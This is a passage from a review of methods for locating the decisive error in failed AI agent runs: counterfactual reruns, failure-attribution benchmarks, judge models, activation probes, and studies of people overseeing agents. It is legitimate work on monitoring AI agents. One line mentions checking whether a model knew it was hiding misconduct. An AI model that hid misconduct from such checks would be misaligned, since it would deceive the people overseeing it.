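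| Turn | Original action and result | Alternative action and result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Reads a test file and finds the tolerance value to correct. Passes. | Reads the documentation and never finds the value. Fails. |
| 12 | Makes a correct edit to the code that saves data. Passes. | Rewrites that code much more broadly and breaks something that worked. Fails. |
| 6 | Edits a validation rule but misspells an error message. Fails. | Makes a similar edit with the right message. Passes. |

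The outcome depended on which file the agent chose to read at turn 3, though it edited no code until turn 7. A review of edits alone would have missed that choice. However, each row compares only one original run with one alternative, and in another run the agent might have found the tolerance value later, in the documentation. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* gives the same caution about its examples.

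In its log of 20,000 forks, the alternative action was immediately invalid in 12% of cases, valid but followed by a failed run in 46%, and valid and followed by a successful run in 42%. The log also gives each group's average difference from the original result. From these averages, one can calculate that valid forks changed the outcome about 32% of the time when the original run had succeeded, but only about 7% of the time when it had failed.

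Changing one action was thus much more likely to break a good run than to rescue a bad one, perhaps partly because many failures come from tasks the agent can hardly ever do. The alternative actions also came from the agent itself, while the corrections in *ReplayRCA* came from models that knew the run had failed, which may explain why those corrections rescued far more runs.

The forks also show how well pivotal steps can be identified from the model's uncertainty and the type of action. In a separate set of 300 runs, 28% of the steps chosen this way were in the top tenth by size of effect, compared with 10% of steps chosen at random. When steps were chosen by uncertainty alone, the figure was 24%, so the type of action added little.

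### Documents removed from search runs

For a search agent, the important step may be a result it read. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) studied an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia up to four times. For 1,000 questions, they deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, and reran the agent from that point. They scored each document by how its removal affected the final answer, the quality of the next search, and the number of turns the agent needed.

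In one question, the agent had to name the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii, who had passed bills to help with global warming. Its first search found a passage that identified Linda Lingle as the sixth governor. The passage doesn't mention her party, so a reader with only the question and that passage could not answer. But it gave the agent the name to search for next, and that search found the party.

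After excluding runs that ended in a single turn, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues had results for 23,322 document removals. The median effect was zero on all three measures. They also measured how much each document helped a separate model answer the question with no other context, which was almost uncorrelated with the effect of removing the document (rank correlation −0.026). In 35.7% of cases, removal made the run worse by the combined score even though the document hadn't helped the separate model.

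The 35.7% figure needs careful interpretation. Only 3.3% of documents helped the separate model at all, while removing a document made the run worse in 36.9% of cases. At those rates, the overlap would be 35.6% even if the two measures were unrelated. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge this and regard the lack of correlation as the real finding. They also found no correlation when they replaced the separate model with standard search-engine scores.

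It is also uncertain how many of the documents in that 36.9% were needed. On average, removing a document slightly improved the final answer. Any small change to what an agent reads can change what it does, for better or worse, and the study has no control, such as removing a document that plainly couldn't matter. Some documents that seemed to help may only have been present when the original run happened to go well.

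The evidence for how documents like the Lingle passage help is more direct. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that names of people, places and other things appeared in the agent's next search 6.1% of the time if they were more common in the documents relevant to the question, compared with 1.5% if they were found only in irrelevant ones. A reviewer can quickly look for such documents by checking where the new words in each search came from.

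## How reliable are importance scores at an affordable number of reruns?

Replay scores a step by comparing success rates, each estimated from a limited number of reruns. With too few reruns, the scores can depend more on luck than on the steps.

### How many reruns a comparison needs

Suppose an experimenter reruns an agent n times with one action and n times with another. Statisticians call each group of reruns an arm. If the true success rates are p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the measured difference is

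√( (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n ).

With 16 reruns per arm and success rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference in success rates is about 18 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a measured drop of 20 points is compatible with anything from a drop of 55 points to a rise of 15.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenter needs roughly

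n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / d²

reruns per arm. The file-server run shows how widely this number can vary:

| Comparison | Change in success rate | Reruns needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Step 4, trusting names and sizes | 80% to 30% | about 12 |
| Step 8, emptying the bin | 20% to 0% | about 31 |
| Step 6, skimming the trial output | 30% to 20% | about 290 |
| A 10-point drop near 50% | 55% to 45% | about 390 |

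A practical number of reruns can therefore detect large drops but not small ones. Many real failures may have no drop as large as the one at step 4, since Shen and colleagues classed 30 of their 47 failures as erosion.

Success rates close to zero also reduce the number of reruns needed, because the results vary less. This is partly why Canale and Soulis could work with five reruns per arm. Their agent rarely succeeded when restarted, so detecting the 51-point gain from the best corrections takes only about eight reruns per arm.

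Scoring a whole transcript makes luck a bigger problem, because the reviewer looks at the highest scores. If no step in a 36-step run matters and each is scored with 16 reruns per arm near 50% success, the largest apparent drop will average about 37 points. In a 500-step run, it will average about 54 points, which is more than the true effect of step 4.

### The same 172 steps measured twice

Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, scored the same steps twice to see how well the results would agree. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, working in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Zhang took four steps from each of 43 recorded runs, 172 in all. Each step had five arms, one for the recorded action and one for each of four alternatives that the model itself had proposed. The score was

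success rate with the recorded action − average success rate with the four alternatives.

Zhang ran each arm 16 times, then another 16 times with different random seeds. This gave two independent banks of 13,760 continuations, or 27,520 in total.

Only three of the 172 scores in the second bank were clearly different from zero, and one in the first. The test allowed for the worst case in all five arms at once, so its intervals were wide, with a median width of 59 points in the second bank. An ordinary interval would be about 36 points wide if the agent succeeded 12% of the time, as it did in Zhang's earlier reruns. An ordinary test might have found more effects, but most steps would probably still have been unclear.

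Zhang also compared the banks using two kinds of correlation. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of numbers follow a straight line, while rank correlation considers only their order. The second bank had 16 reruns per arm throughout:

| Reruns per arm in the first bank | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 |
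| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 |

More reruns made the scores agree much better but hardly improved agreement on how the steps ranked. A few large effects can produce this pattern. Suppose one step in a run of ten has an effect of 50 points, the other nine have none, and each measurement is typically off by 5 points. Two sets of measurements will have a Pearson correlation of about 0.9, because both show the large effect. Their rank correlation will average only about 0.27, because the order of the other nine steps is random.

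Reviewers use the scores to choose which steps to read, so the ranking matters more than the exact scores. In the example, the top-ranked step is the one that matters, but a reviewer who reads the top three will also read two steps that ranked highly by chance, however high the Pearson correlation is.

The 0.330 also mixes steps from different transcripts, while a reviewer usually has to rank steps within one. Zhang found better agreement within single transcripts, where the median rank correlation was 0.600 (95% interval 0.316 to 0.800). This median covers only the 29 transcripts in which the four steps' scores differed in both banks. In the other 14, all four steps had the same score in at least one bank.

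The 43 transcripts contain 258 pairs of steps, 108 of which tied in at least one bank. The banks ordered 103 of the remaining 150 pairs (69%) the same way, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The scores are therefore useful, but this test compared only four widely spaced steps per transcript. A reviewer has to choose among all the steps in a run, and an ALFWorld run could have 50.

Zhang decided in advance to treat a rank correlation below 0.5 across all steps as a failure. The estimate is below 0.5, but its interval runs from 0.13 to 0.52, so in the October 2026 revision of the paper, Zhang calls the evidence for failure only partial.

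### A recovery test on 30 failed runs

Scores with an unreliable order could still point to places where a failed run can be rescued. Zhang tested this on the 30 transcripts that had ended in failure, using four rules to choose one of the four steps in each:

- The confidence rule chose the step where the model had given its own action the lowest probability.
- The implicit-credit rule used the probability that the model gave the action after being told how the run ended, and chose the lowest.
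- The judge rule chose the step that a larger language model had rated lowest.
- The last rule chose at random.

At the chosen step, Zhang picked the alternative action that had succeeded most often in the first bank, then measured that action's success rate in the second bank.

| Rule | Success with the alternative | Success with the recorded action | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 10.2% | 1.7% | 8.5 points |
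| Implicit credit | 10.2% | 1.7% | 8.5 points |
| Judge | 10.4% | 5.4% | 5.0 points |
| Random | 6.9% | 3.8% | 3.1 points |

The 8.5-point gain over the recorded action is distinguishable from zero (interval 0.6 to 20.6), but it doesn't show that the rule chose a good step. The alternative at the confidence rule's step succeeded only 3.3 points more often than the alternative at the random step (interval −2.1 to 13.3). The judge's advantage was 3.5 points (interval 0.0 to 9.0). Confidence and implicit credit chose the same step in 23 of the 30 transcripts, so their matching results don't independently confirm each other.

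Zhang later divided the 8.5 points into three parts. Using the same procedure at all four steps gained 3.75 points on average. Another 2.4 points arose because the confidence rule tended to choose steps where the recorded action did unusually badly. Only the remaining 2.3 points came from finding a step where the alternative did better than average, and that part could also be due to chance.

The test was too small to settle whether the confidence rule beats random choice. Zhang's simulation suggests that, with 30 transcripts, the test would detect a true advantage of 5 points only 46% of the time, compared with 92% with 80 transcripts. None of the rules used the replay scores to choose a step, so the test also can't show whether those scores would have done better.

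In a follow-up, the implicit-credit rule selected from all 36 to 50 eligible steps in each transcript. The selected alternatives succeeded in 6.5% of new reruns, compared with 9.6% when the rule was limited to the original four steps. The wider selection did not visibly help, but Zhang gives no interval for the difference, which may be noise.

### Replays of a coding agent

A stronger agent on a different task gave a similar result. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenAI's Codex tool running GPT-5.5. The agent read a description of a software problem and had to name the files that needed changing. The researchers chose five evenly spaced points in runs on 38 tasks, which gave 190 prefixes, and reran the agent eight times from each. Where the agent always took the same next action, they substituted a different one and let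 the run continue. The experiment took 1,901 continuations and 12.7 hours.

About ten of the 190 step effects (5.3%) were significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce. None remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. In half of the stretches between points, the reruns showed no variation.

He and colleagues then asked where the variation between reruns came from. After they adjusted for the average result at each point, the agent's task explained 64% of the differences in variability, compared with about 20% in shuffled data. A step's position and the type of tool explained almost nothing. Some tasks were unpredictable almost wherever the researchers restarted them, and others nearly always ended the same way.

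They conclude that uncertainty is mainly a property of tasks, and that more reruns alone are unlikely to make individual steps measurable. The first conclusion fits their data, but the second goes beyond the evidence. With eight pass-or-fail reruns per arm, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the pass rate centred on 50% only if the drop is at least about 57 points, such as from 79% to 21%.

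The variance of results at a point also doesn't show how much a step changed the average. At step 4 of the file-server run, the success rate falls from 80% to 30%, but the variance, p(1 − p), rises only from 0.16 to 0.21. Someone studying variance could easily overlook the most important step in that run.

The agent also found every required file in 94% of the full set of 499 tasks, which left little room for large effects. Longer jobs with more ways to fail may contain steps whose effects are easier to detect.

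The study suggests two ways to save reruns. The first is to rerun the whole task a few times before testing individual steps. If the task nearly always ends the same way, redrawing individual steps is unlikely to reveal much. The second is to use a graded result instead of pass or fail. When He and colleagues scored the agent by the share of required files it found, the typical effect rose from 1.6 to 2.5 times its standard deviation. The number of reruns needed is inversely proportional to the square of that ratio, so the graded score would need about 57% fewer. A file-server experiment could count how many ledgers survived.

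### Confidence and entropy as cheap selectors

A developer can read the model's probabilities without any reruns. One selector flags the steps where the model assigned a low probability to the action it chose. Another uses entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many possible actions.

Some evidence supports these selectors. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, choosing steps by uncertainty found the largest effects more than twice as often as choosing at random. Zhang also cites CARL, a 2025 method for training agents, where critical steps had higher entropy than ordinary ones. The difference is large enough that, if one critical step were compared with one ordinary step, the critical step would have higher entropy about 71% of the time. If the entropies follow bell-shaped distributions and critical steps are rare, reading the 13% of steps with the highest entropy would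 catch about 36% of the critical ones.

Zhang's own results are less encouraging. In 37 transcripts with three reruns per arm, the median rank correlation with the replay score was −0.03 for the model's confidence and 0.02 for implicit credit. Implicit credit and confidence had a correlation of 0.86 with each other.

Noise in the replay scores weakens their measured correlation with uncertainty. In one of Zhang's simulations, a true correlation of about 0.25 was measured as 0.13. The correlation also depends on the direction of each effect, because the replay score is positive when the recorded action helped and negative when it hurt. If uncertain steps had large effects in both directions, the correlation could be near zero even though uncertainty predicted well which steps had large effects.

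Zhang also tried a rule that flagged the 13.1% of steps where the model was least confident. It caught 11.9% of the 540 steps with a nonzero replay score, no better than chance. This is only weak evidence that the rule would miss important steps, because a nonzero score means very little. With three reruns in each of five arms, the score is zero only if the recorded action's successes are exactly a fifth of the total, so a single success among the 15 reruns makes the score nonzero, whichever arm it falls in. Zhang calculated that this arithmetic alone would produce about 537 nonzero scores, almost exactly the number observed.

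The October revision is more cautious on these points than the paper first posted in August 2026. An earlier version said that implicit credit largely reflected how probable the action was, and that no causal signal remained after controlling for that probability. The revision says the association doesn't rule out causal information. It also now describes the 540 steps only as having nonzero scores, not as pivotal.

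Entropy also did poorly in the coding study. He and colleagues estimated it with a separate model that predicted the agent's next action. The correlation between estimated entropy and how much the final results varied was −0.09 (interval −0.24 to 0.06). An agent may be uncertain about its next action even when the outcome is not in doubt, such as when it is deciding which of two useful files to open first.

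High confidence doesn't make a step safe to skip. In one of Zhang's runs, the agent tried to take a cloth from the same place four times in a row, even though the environment's output after the first attempt said that nothing happened. The model's confidence in the later repetitions exceeded 0.9999. A search for low-confidence steps would miss such a loop, but a reader or a simple check for repeated actions would catch it.

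These selectors may be most useful for deciding which actions are worth redrawing. In a small probe by He and colleagues, the agent took the same kind of action in every rerun at five of ten points. Skipping such points would halve the number of redraws and lose little, since redrawing can't measure the importance of a decision that always comes out the same.

### Screening with few reruns and confirming with many

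Another way to save reruns is to predict every step's effect and replay only some of the steps. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* does this when training search agents. A predictor gives each decision a provisional score d. The method then replays a random selection of decisions and corrects their scores:

score = d + (D − d) / q,

where D is the difference in outcome that the replay measured, and q is the chance that the method would select that decision. Decisions without a replay keep the score d. In an artificial environment with known answers, the correction reduced the error from 0.116 to 0.067. Choosing decisions uniformly at random did slightly better on this measure, at 0.065. The paper attributes the ranking to the replays, not to the predictor.

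The scores are right on average, which suits training on many thousands of decisions, but they can mislead a reviewer with one transcript. Suppose a step has a predicted effect of 0.1 and a 1 in 20 chance of being replayed, and its replay shows a difference of 1. The corrected score is 0.1 + 20 × 0.9 = 18.1, although no true effect can exceed 1. Steps that happened to be replayed would therefore fill the top of the reviewer's list.

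A two-stage search suits a single transcript better. The experimenter scores every step with a few reruns, keeps the steps with the largest apparent drops, and measures those again with many more. Suppose a run has 36 steps, only one of which matters, and success rates are near 50%. After screening with 16 reruns per arm, the chance that this step is among the top five is roughly:

| True drop at the step | Chance of reaching the second stage |
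|---|---|
| 10 points | 30% |
| 20 points | 50% |
| 30 points | 71% |
| 50 points | 95% |

Choosing five steps at random would include the pivotal step 14% of the time. Screening takes 1,152 reruns, and testing five steps with 390 reruns per arm takes another 3,900. The total of 5,052 is less than a fifth of the 28,080 needed to test every step with 390 reruns per arm. If only drops of 30 points or more matter, about 40 reruns per arm are enough for the second stage, and the total falls to about 1,550. For long agent runs, even that may cost more than having a person read the transcript.

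The second stage has to use new reruns, because the largest apparent drops are partly due to chance. Zhang's recovery test did this by choosing actions with one bank of reruns and measuring them with the other. The test also gives some idea of how many reruns the first stage needs. For the confidence rule, choosing the alternative action with one or three reruns per arm gained 4.4 points, compared with 8.3 points for eight reruns and 8.5 for 16, although these differences are uncertain.

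Screening therefore works for large drops but can't detect small ones. If a failure consists of ten drops of 5 points each, detecting any one of them near 50% success would take about 1,570 reruns per arm. Together they might lower the success rate from 75% to 25%, and about 12 reruns at each end of the stretch would be enough to detect that. The reviewer would then know which ten steps to read, but not which of them mattered most.

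## Can a language model pick out the decisive step by reading the transcript?

Scoring every step of an average failed search run with 100 rollouts per step would take about 117 million tokens. A language model can read the same transcript once, using about 65,000 tokens, and predict which step was at fault. Researchers call this task failure attribution, and a model that reads the whole transcript, including the ending, is called a full-trace judge.

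### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark that many later methods use. It contains 184 failed runs in which teams of agents tried to answer real-world questions, mostly by searching the web. Each run is labelled with the agent at fault and the step where it went wrong. An algorithm assembled the teams in 126 of the runs, which have at most ten steps each. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have 5 to 130 steps.

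The label marks the decisive error, defined here as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success if later steps could change in response.

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of reading a transcript, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows how often GPT-4o named exactly the right step, averaged over tests with and without the correct answer to the question.

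| Strategy | What the judge does | Algorithm-generated runs | Hand-built system |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | Reads everything, then names a step | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| Step by step | Reads one more step at a time and stops at the first mistake | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Binary search | Repeatedly chooses the half that contains the mistake | 20.3% | 6.9% |
| Random choice | | 19.1% | 4.2% |

Of the three strategies, reading step by step found the exact step most often, with an average accuracy of 14.2% across the two groups, compared with 11.6% for random choice. Reading everything at once found the exact step least often, but it identified the agent at fault 53.5% of the time, more than either other strategy. On the hand-built system's runs, it also came within five steps of the labeled step 43.1% of the time, compared with 33.6% for reading step by step. All three strategies did worse on longer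 runs, and they almost never found the exact step in runs of 93 to 130 steps.

These 2025 results come from a model that is now old. The best current methods find the exact step in about half of the 184 runs.

### Separating an error from its consequences

Most newer methods try to stop the judge from blaming a step that only repeats an earlier mistake. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a Who&When run in which the agents had to count the films that two rankings share. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table of film rankings, which another agent used at step 16 to compare the rankings. At step 19, the team reported five shared films instead of the correct six.

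The table from step 12 correctly listed *Demon Slayer* tenth in the domestic ranking and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. At step 16, the agent put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten and left out *Demon Slayer*. Step 19 passed on the resulting wrong count, so step 16 is the decisive error. A reviewer who read only step 16 would see a plausible list of films and would need the table to notice the missing one.

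DeFA, the method that Deng and colleagues propose, looks for such connections in five stages:

1. It divides a long transcript into segments. A model analyses each segment in full, together with summaries of the others.
2. The model links each step to the earlier steps whose results it uses. Here that gives 12 → 16 → 19.
3. It lists steps that may have broken the task's requirements.
4. It traces where each suspected error came from and whether later steps repeated it, made it worse or corrected it.
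5. It chooses the decisive error by asking whether the agent could have acted correctly at that point, and whether doing so would have saved the run.

DeFA relies on reading and judgement, without any reruns, and uses about nine model calls per transcript. With the open model GLM-5.2, it found the exact step in 52.7% of runs. The links between candidate steps are an important part of the method. When the final stage received the same candidates without these links, accuracy fell to 40.2%.

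The labelled step was among DeFA's final candidates in 83.2% of runs. It was absent from the list in the other 17%, and in about 30% of all runs it was on the list but DeFA selected a different step. A reviewer might therefore get more from the list than from the single answer, if the list is short enough.

*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses similar links, but first has the model describe how the task should be done. The model does this before seeing the intermediate steps, because a run can look consistent after an early mistake. FALAT then labels the relationships between suspicious steps. The labels include building on an earlier step, correcting one, and reaching a dead end, where no later step used the result. In the file-server run, the wrong drive size at step 2 is a dead end, and the deletion script at step 5 builds on the decision at step 4. Applied correctly, the labels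 would rule out step 2 and lead from step 5 back to step 4. FALAT keeps up to three candidates and assesses whether fixing each one would have led to the expected answer.

Barke and colleagues introduced AgentRx in 2026. As Deng and colleagues describe it, AgentRx gives a judge a list of validated violations of explicit constraints. But a violation can come well after its cause. The file-server agent had to keep a copy of every file, and it broke that rule for good only when it emptied the bin at step 8. The judge would still have to trace the loss back to step 4.

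A user's complaint can give the judge a more specific starting point than the fact that the run failed. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works backwards from such complaints and uses a model to assess hypothetical repairs. It can also attribute a failure to an omission, such as not reading the list of ledgers properly. Who&When has no user complaints, so the method writes substitutes from what is known about each failure. It improved accuracy by 36.59% on the algorithm-generated runs and 13.51% on the hand-built system's runs, relative to the strongest competing method on each.

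### Training a model to find the step

Another approach is to train a model on failures where the faulty step is known. AgenTracer (Guibin Zhang and colleagues, 2025) creates training examples by replaying runs with corrected steps and by inserting errors into runs. It then uses reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model to identify the faulty step.

*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's internal activations instead of its written answer. An open model reads the transcript, and a small trained network turns the model's activations at each step into a score. The training set contains 1,496 failed runs, plus 1,044 successful ones as examples of normal steps.

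Labelling steps by hand is slow, so some researchers try to avoid it. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents SOAP, a method that needs only a collection of runs known to have failed. Most steps are ordinary even in failed runs, so SOAP learns the common patterns in a model's activations and gives high scores to steps that fit them poorly.

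The most unusual step may still be a consequence of the error. In one of their examples, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and then makes several failed attempts to recover, which look worse than the click. SOAP therefore passes some of the blame back:

adjusted score = step's own score + γ × average score of the later steps that depend on it.

SOAP estimates dependence from attention, so later steps that attend strongly to the click count for more in the average. The setting γ, between 0 and 1, controls how much blame moves back. SOAP still relies on some labels, because the researchers used labelled runs to choose γ and other settings.

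Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, get a score from two versions of the same model, one before and one after reinforcement learning. For an action a in situation s, the score is

β × ln(probability of a after training / probability of a before training),

where β is a positive constant. A negative score means that training made the action less likely, which suggests it was a poor choice. They prove that this ratio equals the advantage of the action under ideal training, and report that on Who&When it comes close to the step accuracy of a method trained for the task. It needs no labels, but it does need the probabilities from both versions of the model.

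### How accurate are these methods now?

Some of the progress since 2025 comes from better models. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent commercial models on Who&When with direct prompts and no special method. The table shows how often these models and the methods above named the exact step. Where a source gives only separate results for the two groups of runs, the last column gives their average, weighted by the number of runs in each group.

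| Method | Algorithm-generated runs | Hand-built system | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% | 14% |
| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 20.4% | 7.9% | 16% |
| AgenTracer | 37.3% | 20.7% | 32% |
| AgentRx, with three models | – | – | 35.9% to 39.7% |
| FALAT | 46.0% | 29.1% | 41% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% | 41.6% |
| SOAP | 47.6% | 34.5% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, direct prompt | 46.0% | 39.3% | 44% |
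| Claude Opus 5, direct prompt | 50.8% | 35.7% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, direct prompt | 52.4% | 35.7% | 47% |
| DeFA, with three models | – | – | 48.9% to 52.7% |

DeFA has the highest score, but directly prompted commercial models come close, and the difference could easily be chance. The percentages for the commercial models imply test sets of only 63 and 28 runs, so one run changes the result for the hand-built system by 3.6 points.

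DeFA clearly helps when the model stays the same. With GLM-5.2, DeFA found the exact step in 52.7% of runs, compared with 27.2% for reading step by step and 17.9% for reading everything at once. Results also depend heavily on the choice of model. Jin and colleagues got only 32.0% and 19.0% on the two groups when they had GPT-5.6 Luna read step by step.

Finding the decisive step in a long transcript is still hard. On Who&When runs with 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found the exact step 17.2% of the time. That is far better than guessing, but a reviewer who trusted the answer would start from the wrong step in about five runs out of six.

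Near misses are more common. DeFA came within three steps of the label in 71.7% of all runs, and reading the whole transcript at once did so in 68.5%. However, most Who&When runs have at most ten steps, so a margin of three steps on either side often covers most of the transcript.

Results for lists of several candidate steps should also be compared with chance. On one set of 85 failed runs, ReCast's first choice was right 35.7% of the time, and its top five steps included the right one 78.0% of the time. A single random choice was right about 12.5% of the time, so five random steps might include the right one around 60% of the time.

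### What models know but don't say

Zheng and colleagues also asked whether models fail at this task because they lack the information or because they don't use it. For each of seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations at the end of a step and scores how likely that step is to be the faulty one.

The probes did much better than the models' own answers. On the algorithm-generated runs, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model found the right step 14.3% of the time with its best prompt, and the probe found it 47.6% of the time. On the hand-built system's runs, the figures were 7.1% and 28.6%.

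They then looked for the attention heads involved. Some heads, called locators, attend most to the faulty step when the model is about to answer. Others, called writers, have the most direct influence on which step number the model outputs. If the two groups are only weakly connected, the model could locate the faulty step internally and still output a different one.

To test this, Zheng and colleagues took a vote among up to five locator heads and adjusted the writer heads to favour the winning step. This method, which they call grafting, raised the Qwen model's accuracy from 14.3% to 30.2% on the algorithm-generated runs and from 7.1% to 10.7% on the others. The model therefore had useful information that its normal answers didn't reflect.

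The comparison somewhat exaggerates how much information the models have about the decisive step. The researchers trained the probes on labelled Who&When runs and used such labels to choose the locator heads, whereas the prompted models got no training on the task. A probe may pick up patterns in how annotators label runs as well as the model's own representation of the failure. The study also examined only small models. GPT-5.6 Terra's direct answers were more accurate on the algorithm-generated runs than any of the probes, and the results don't show whether it too has information that its answers don't use.

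### How seeing the ending shifts the blame

Because a full-trace judge reads the whole transcript, later events can mislead it about how much an earlier step mattered. In the file-server run, the agent emptied the bin at step 8 while the ledgers were still in it. If the judge takes that as given, the run fails whatever the agent did at step 4, so step 4 seems to make no difference. But emptying the bin was harmful only because the decision at step 4 had led the agent to delete the ledgers.

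Later steps are partly consequences of the step being judged, so holding them fixed is an error, which statisticians call post-treatment bias. Resampling avoids this error by letting the later steps change.

He and colleagues tested whether a judge model blames a different step when it can see what happened after the step it is scoring. They had the same model assess 70 coding runs under both conditions, with the same instructions. When it could see what followed, it blamed a later step in 59 runs and the same step in ten. The average shift was 53.7% of the run's length (95% interval 45.9% to 61.0%). The researchers repeated the test on 23 of the runs with three judge models, and blame moved later with all three, by 39% to 53% of the run's length.

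The judge that saw everything mostly chose steps that handled or revealed one of the files the agent was supposed to find. These made up 41% of all steps but 90% of its choices, and among them it tended to choose the later ones. It seems to have chosen steps for their clear relevance to the answer rather than their effect on the outcome.

The experiment shows that seeing the ending changes the verdict, but it doesn't show which verdict is right. A judge that can't see the ending may blame a harmless error. If it read the file-server run only up to step 2, it would see a wrong drive size and might reasonably blame that, since it couldn't know that the agent would never use the number. One compromise is to use the full transcript to find the errors that affected the outcome, then judge each one again using only what the agent knew at the time. Where replay is possible, rerunning the agent with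 the step corrected is a more direct check.

### What the labels measure

Accuracy on Who&When measures agreement with people who read the logs. The definition of a decisive error depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted correctly, but the annotators had to judge this themselves. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the 184 runs, or about 27 minutes per run. They marked 15% to 30% of their first labels as uncertain, and sometimes disagreed when they voted on each other's uncertain cases. They discussed these disagreements until they agreed on a label.

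The final labels were therefore chosen carefully, but a judge that picks a different step isn't necessarily wrong. He and colleagues add that annotators could all agree a step was faulty even if it had no effect on the outcome.

The origin of a failure and its decisive step can also be different steps in the same run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) looks for the origin, which it defines as the earliest point where the run went off course in a way that led to the failure. In its comparison with 88 Who&When runs, it counts only an origin after the labelled step as a disagreement. It treats an earlier origin as consistent with the label, because the agent may still have been able to recover at that point.

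Researchers can avoid uncertain labels by inserting the errors themselves, as in Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark from 2026. But inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple ranker that compares the words and character sequences in each step. The ranker found 90.9% of the errors in 6,257 Who&When Pro runs, but only 27.1% of those in TraceElephant, a set of 218 natural failures.

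The gap doesn't prove that inserted errors leave obvious traces in the wording, because the two datasets also differ in other ways. The Who&When Pro runs averaged about six candidate steps, compared with about 27 in the TraceElephant runs, so guessing is much easier on Who&When Pro. The ranker also had far more Who&When Pro examples to learn from. Still, a reviewer should expect performance on a long transcript of a natural failure to be much closer to 27% than to 91%.

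In all of these benchmarks, the judge is also told that the run failed, which a reviewer often doesn't know. A judge that must name a step will name one even when nothing went wrong, and tests that contain only failures can't measure how often it would raise a false alarm. The benchmarks also give no credit for finding a problem that didn't cause the failure. If the file-server agent had finished its task perfectly but had also opened the payroll folder without a reason, its run would not be in the benchmark. Huo and colleagues point out that agents can fail silently, producing wrong or unsafe output with no error message to prompt anyone to look for the cause.

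### Do interpretability tools help the reader?

If reading a transcript isn't enough, information from inside the model that produced it might help. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. Their system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, then edits the prompt and samples the model again to measure how each edit actually affects the behaviour.

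In one case, a model made a coding mistake because a function had misleading parameter names. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, had to predict from the transcript whether a particular edit, such as renaming the parameters, would change the behaviour. Some versions of this predictor could also use one of three tools that read the first model's activations and describe what they seem to represent.

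None of the tools improved on reading the transcript alone, across two target models and predictors from three model families. In the coding case, one tool's output did help by indicating that the model was probably generating a random integer between a minimum and a maximum. In other cases, the tools missed the relevant information or misled the predictor. Their output usually described both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, which the transcript already showed, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

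The test didn't include finding the decisive step in a long agent run, and most of the behaviours were fairly simple. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic often uses these tools for more complex questions, such as whether a model knew it was hiding misconduct, and that they may still be useful there. They recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive.

This result is compatible with the success of Zheng and colleagues' probes, which were trained on labelled examples for one specific task and read the activations of the model judging the transcript. The CHIVE test used general-purpose tools that read the activations of the model being judged. Training on the right examples also helped in the CHIVE study. After Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on the results of earlier prompt edits, both became substantially better at predicting how new edits would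 change their own behaviour, including in a type of test that was not in the training data.

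## Do people find more errors when shown selected or condensed steps?

Picking out the right step helps only if the reader notices what is wrong with it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence, from three studies at Microsoft with twelve participants each. The final design tested seemed to help people find errors faster, but they did not find more of them. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right.

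### Reading the full display

The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, runs code and works with files. Its display lists the plan, every action, a summary of each group of actions, and screenshots that the user can open from the text.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna appetisers from a recipe site, and calculating how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Sixteen of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. Participants found the display long and repetitive. Several looked mainly at the final answer, and others checked the steps only if something in the answer seemed unlikely.

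The errors were often small. The log for one pizza order recorded three added items, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer, so the 16 wrong results include some errors that people had seen.

### Three shorter displays

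The second study compared three ways of condensing a finished run. The researchers made each display by hand:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes, in order.
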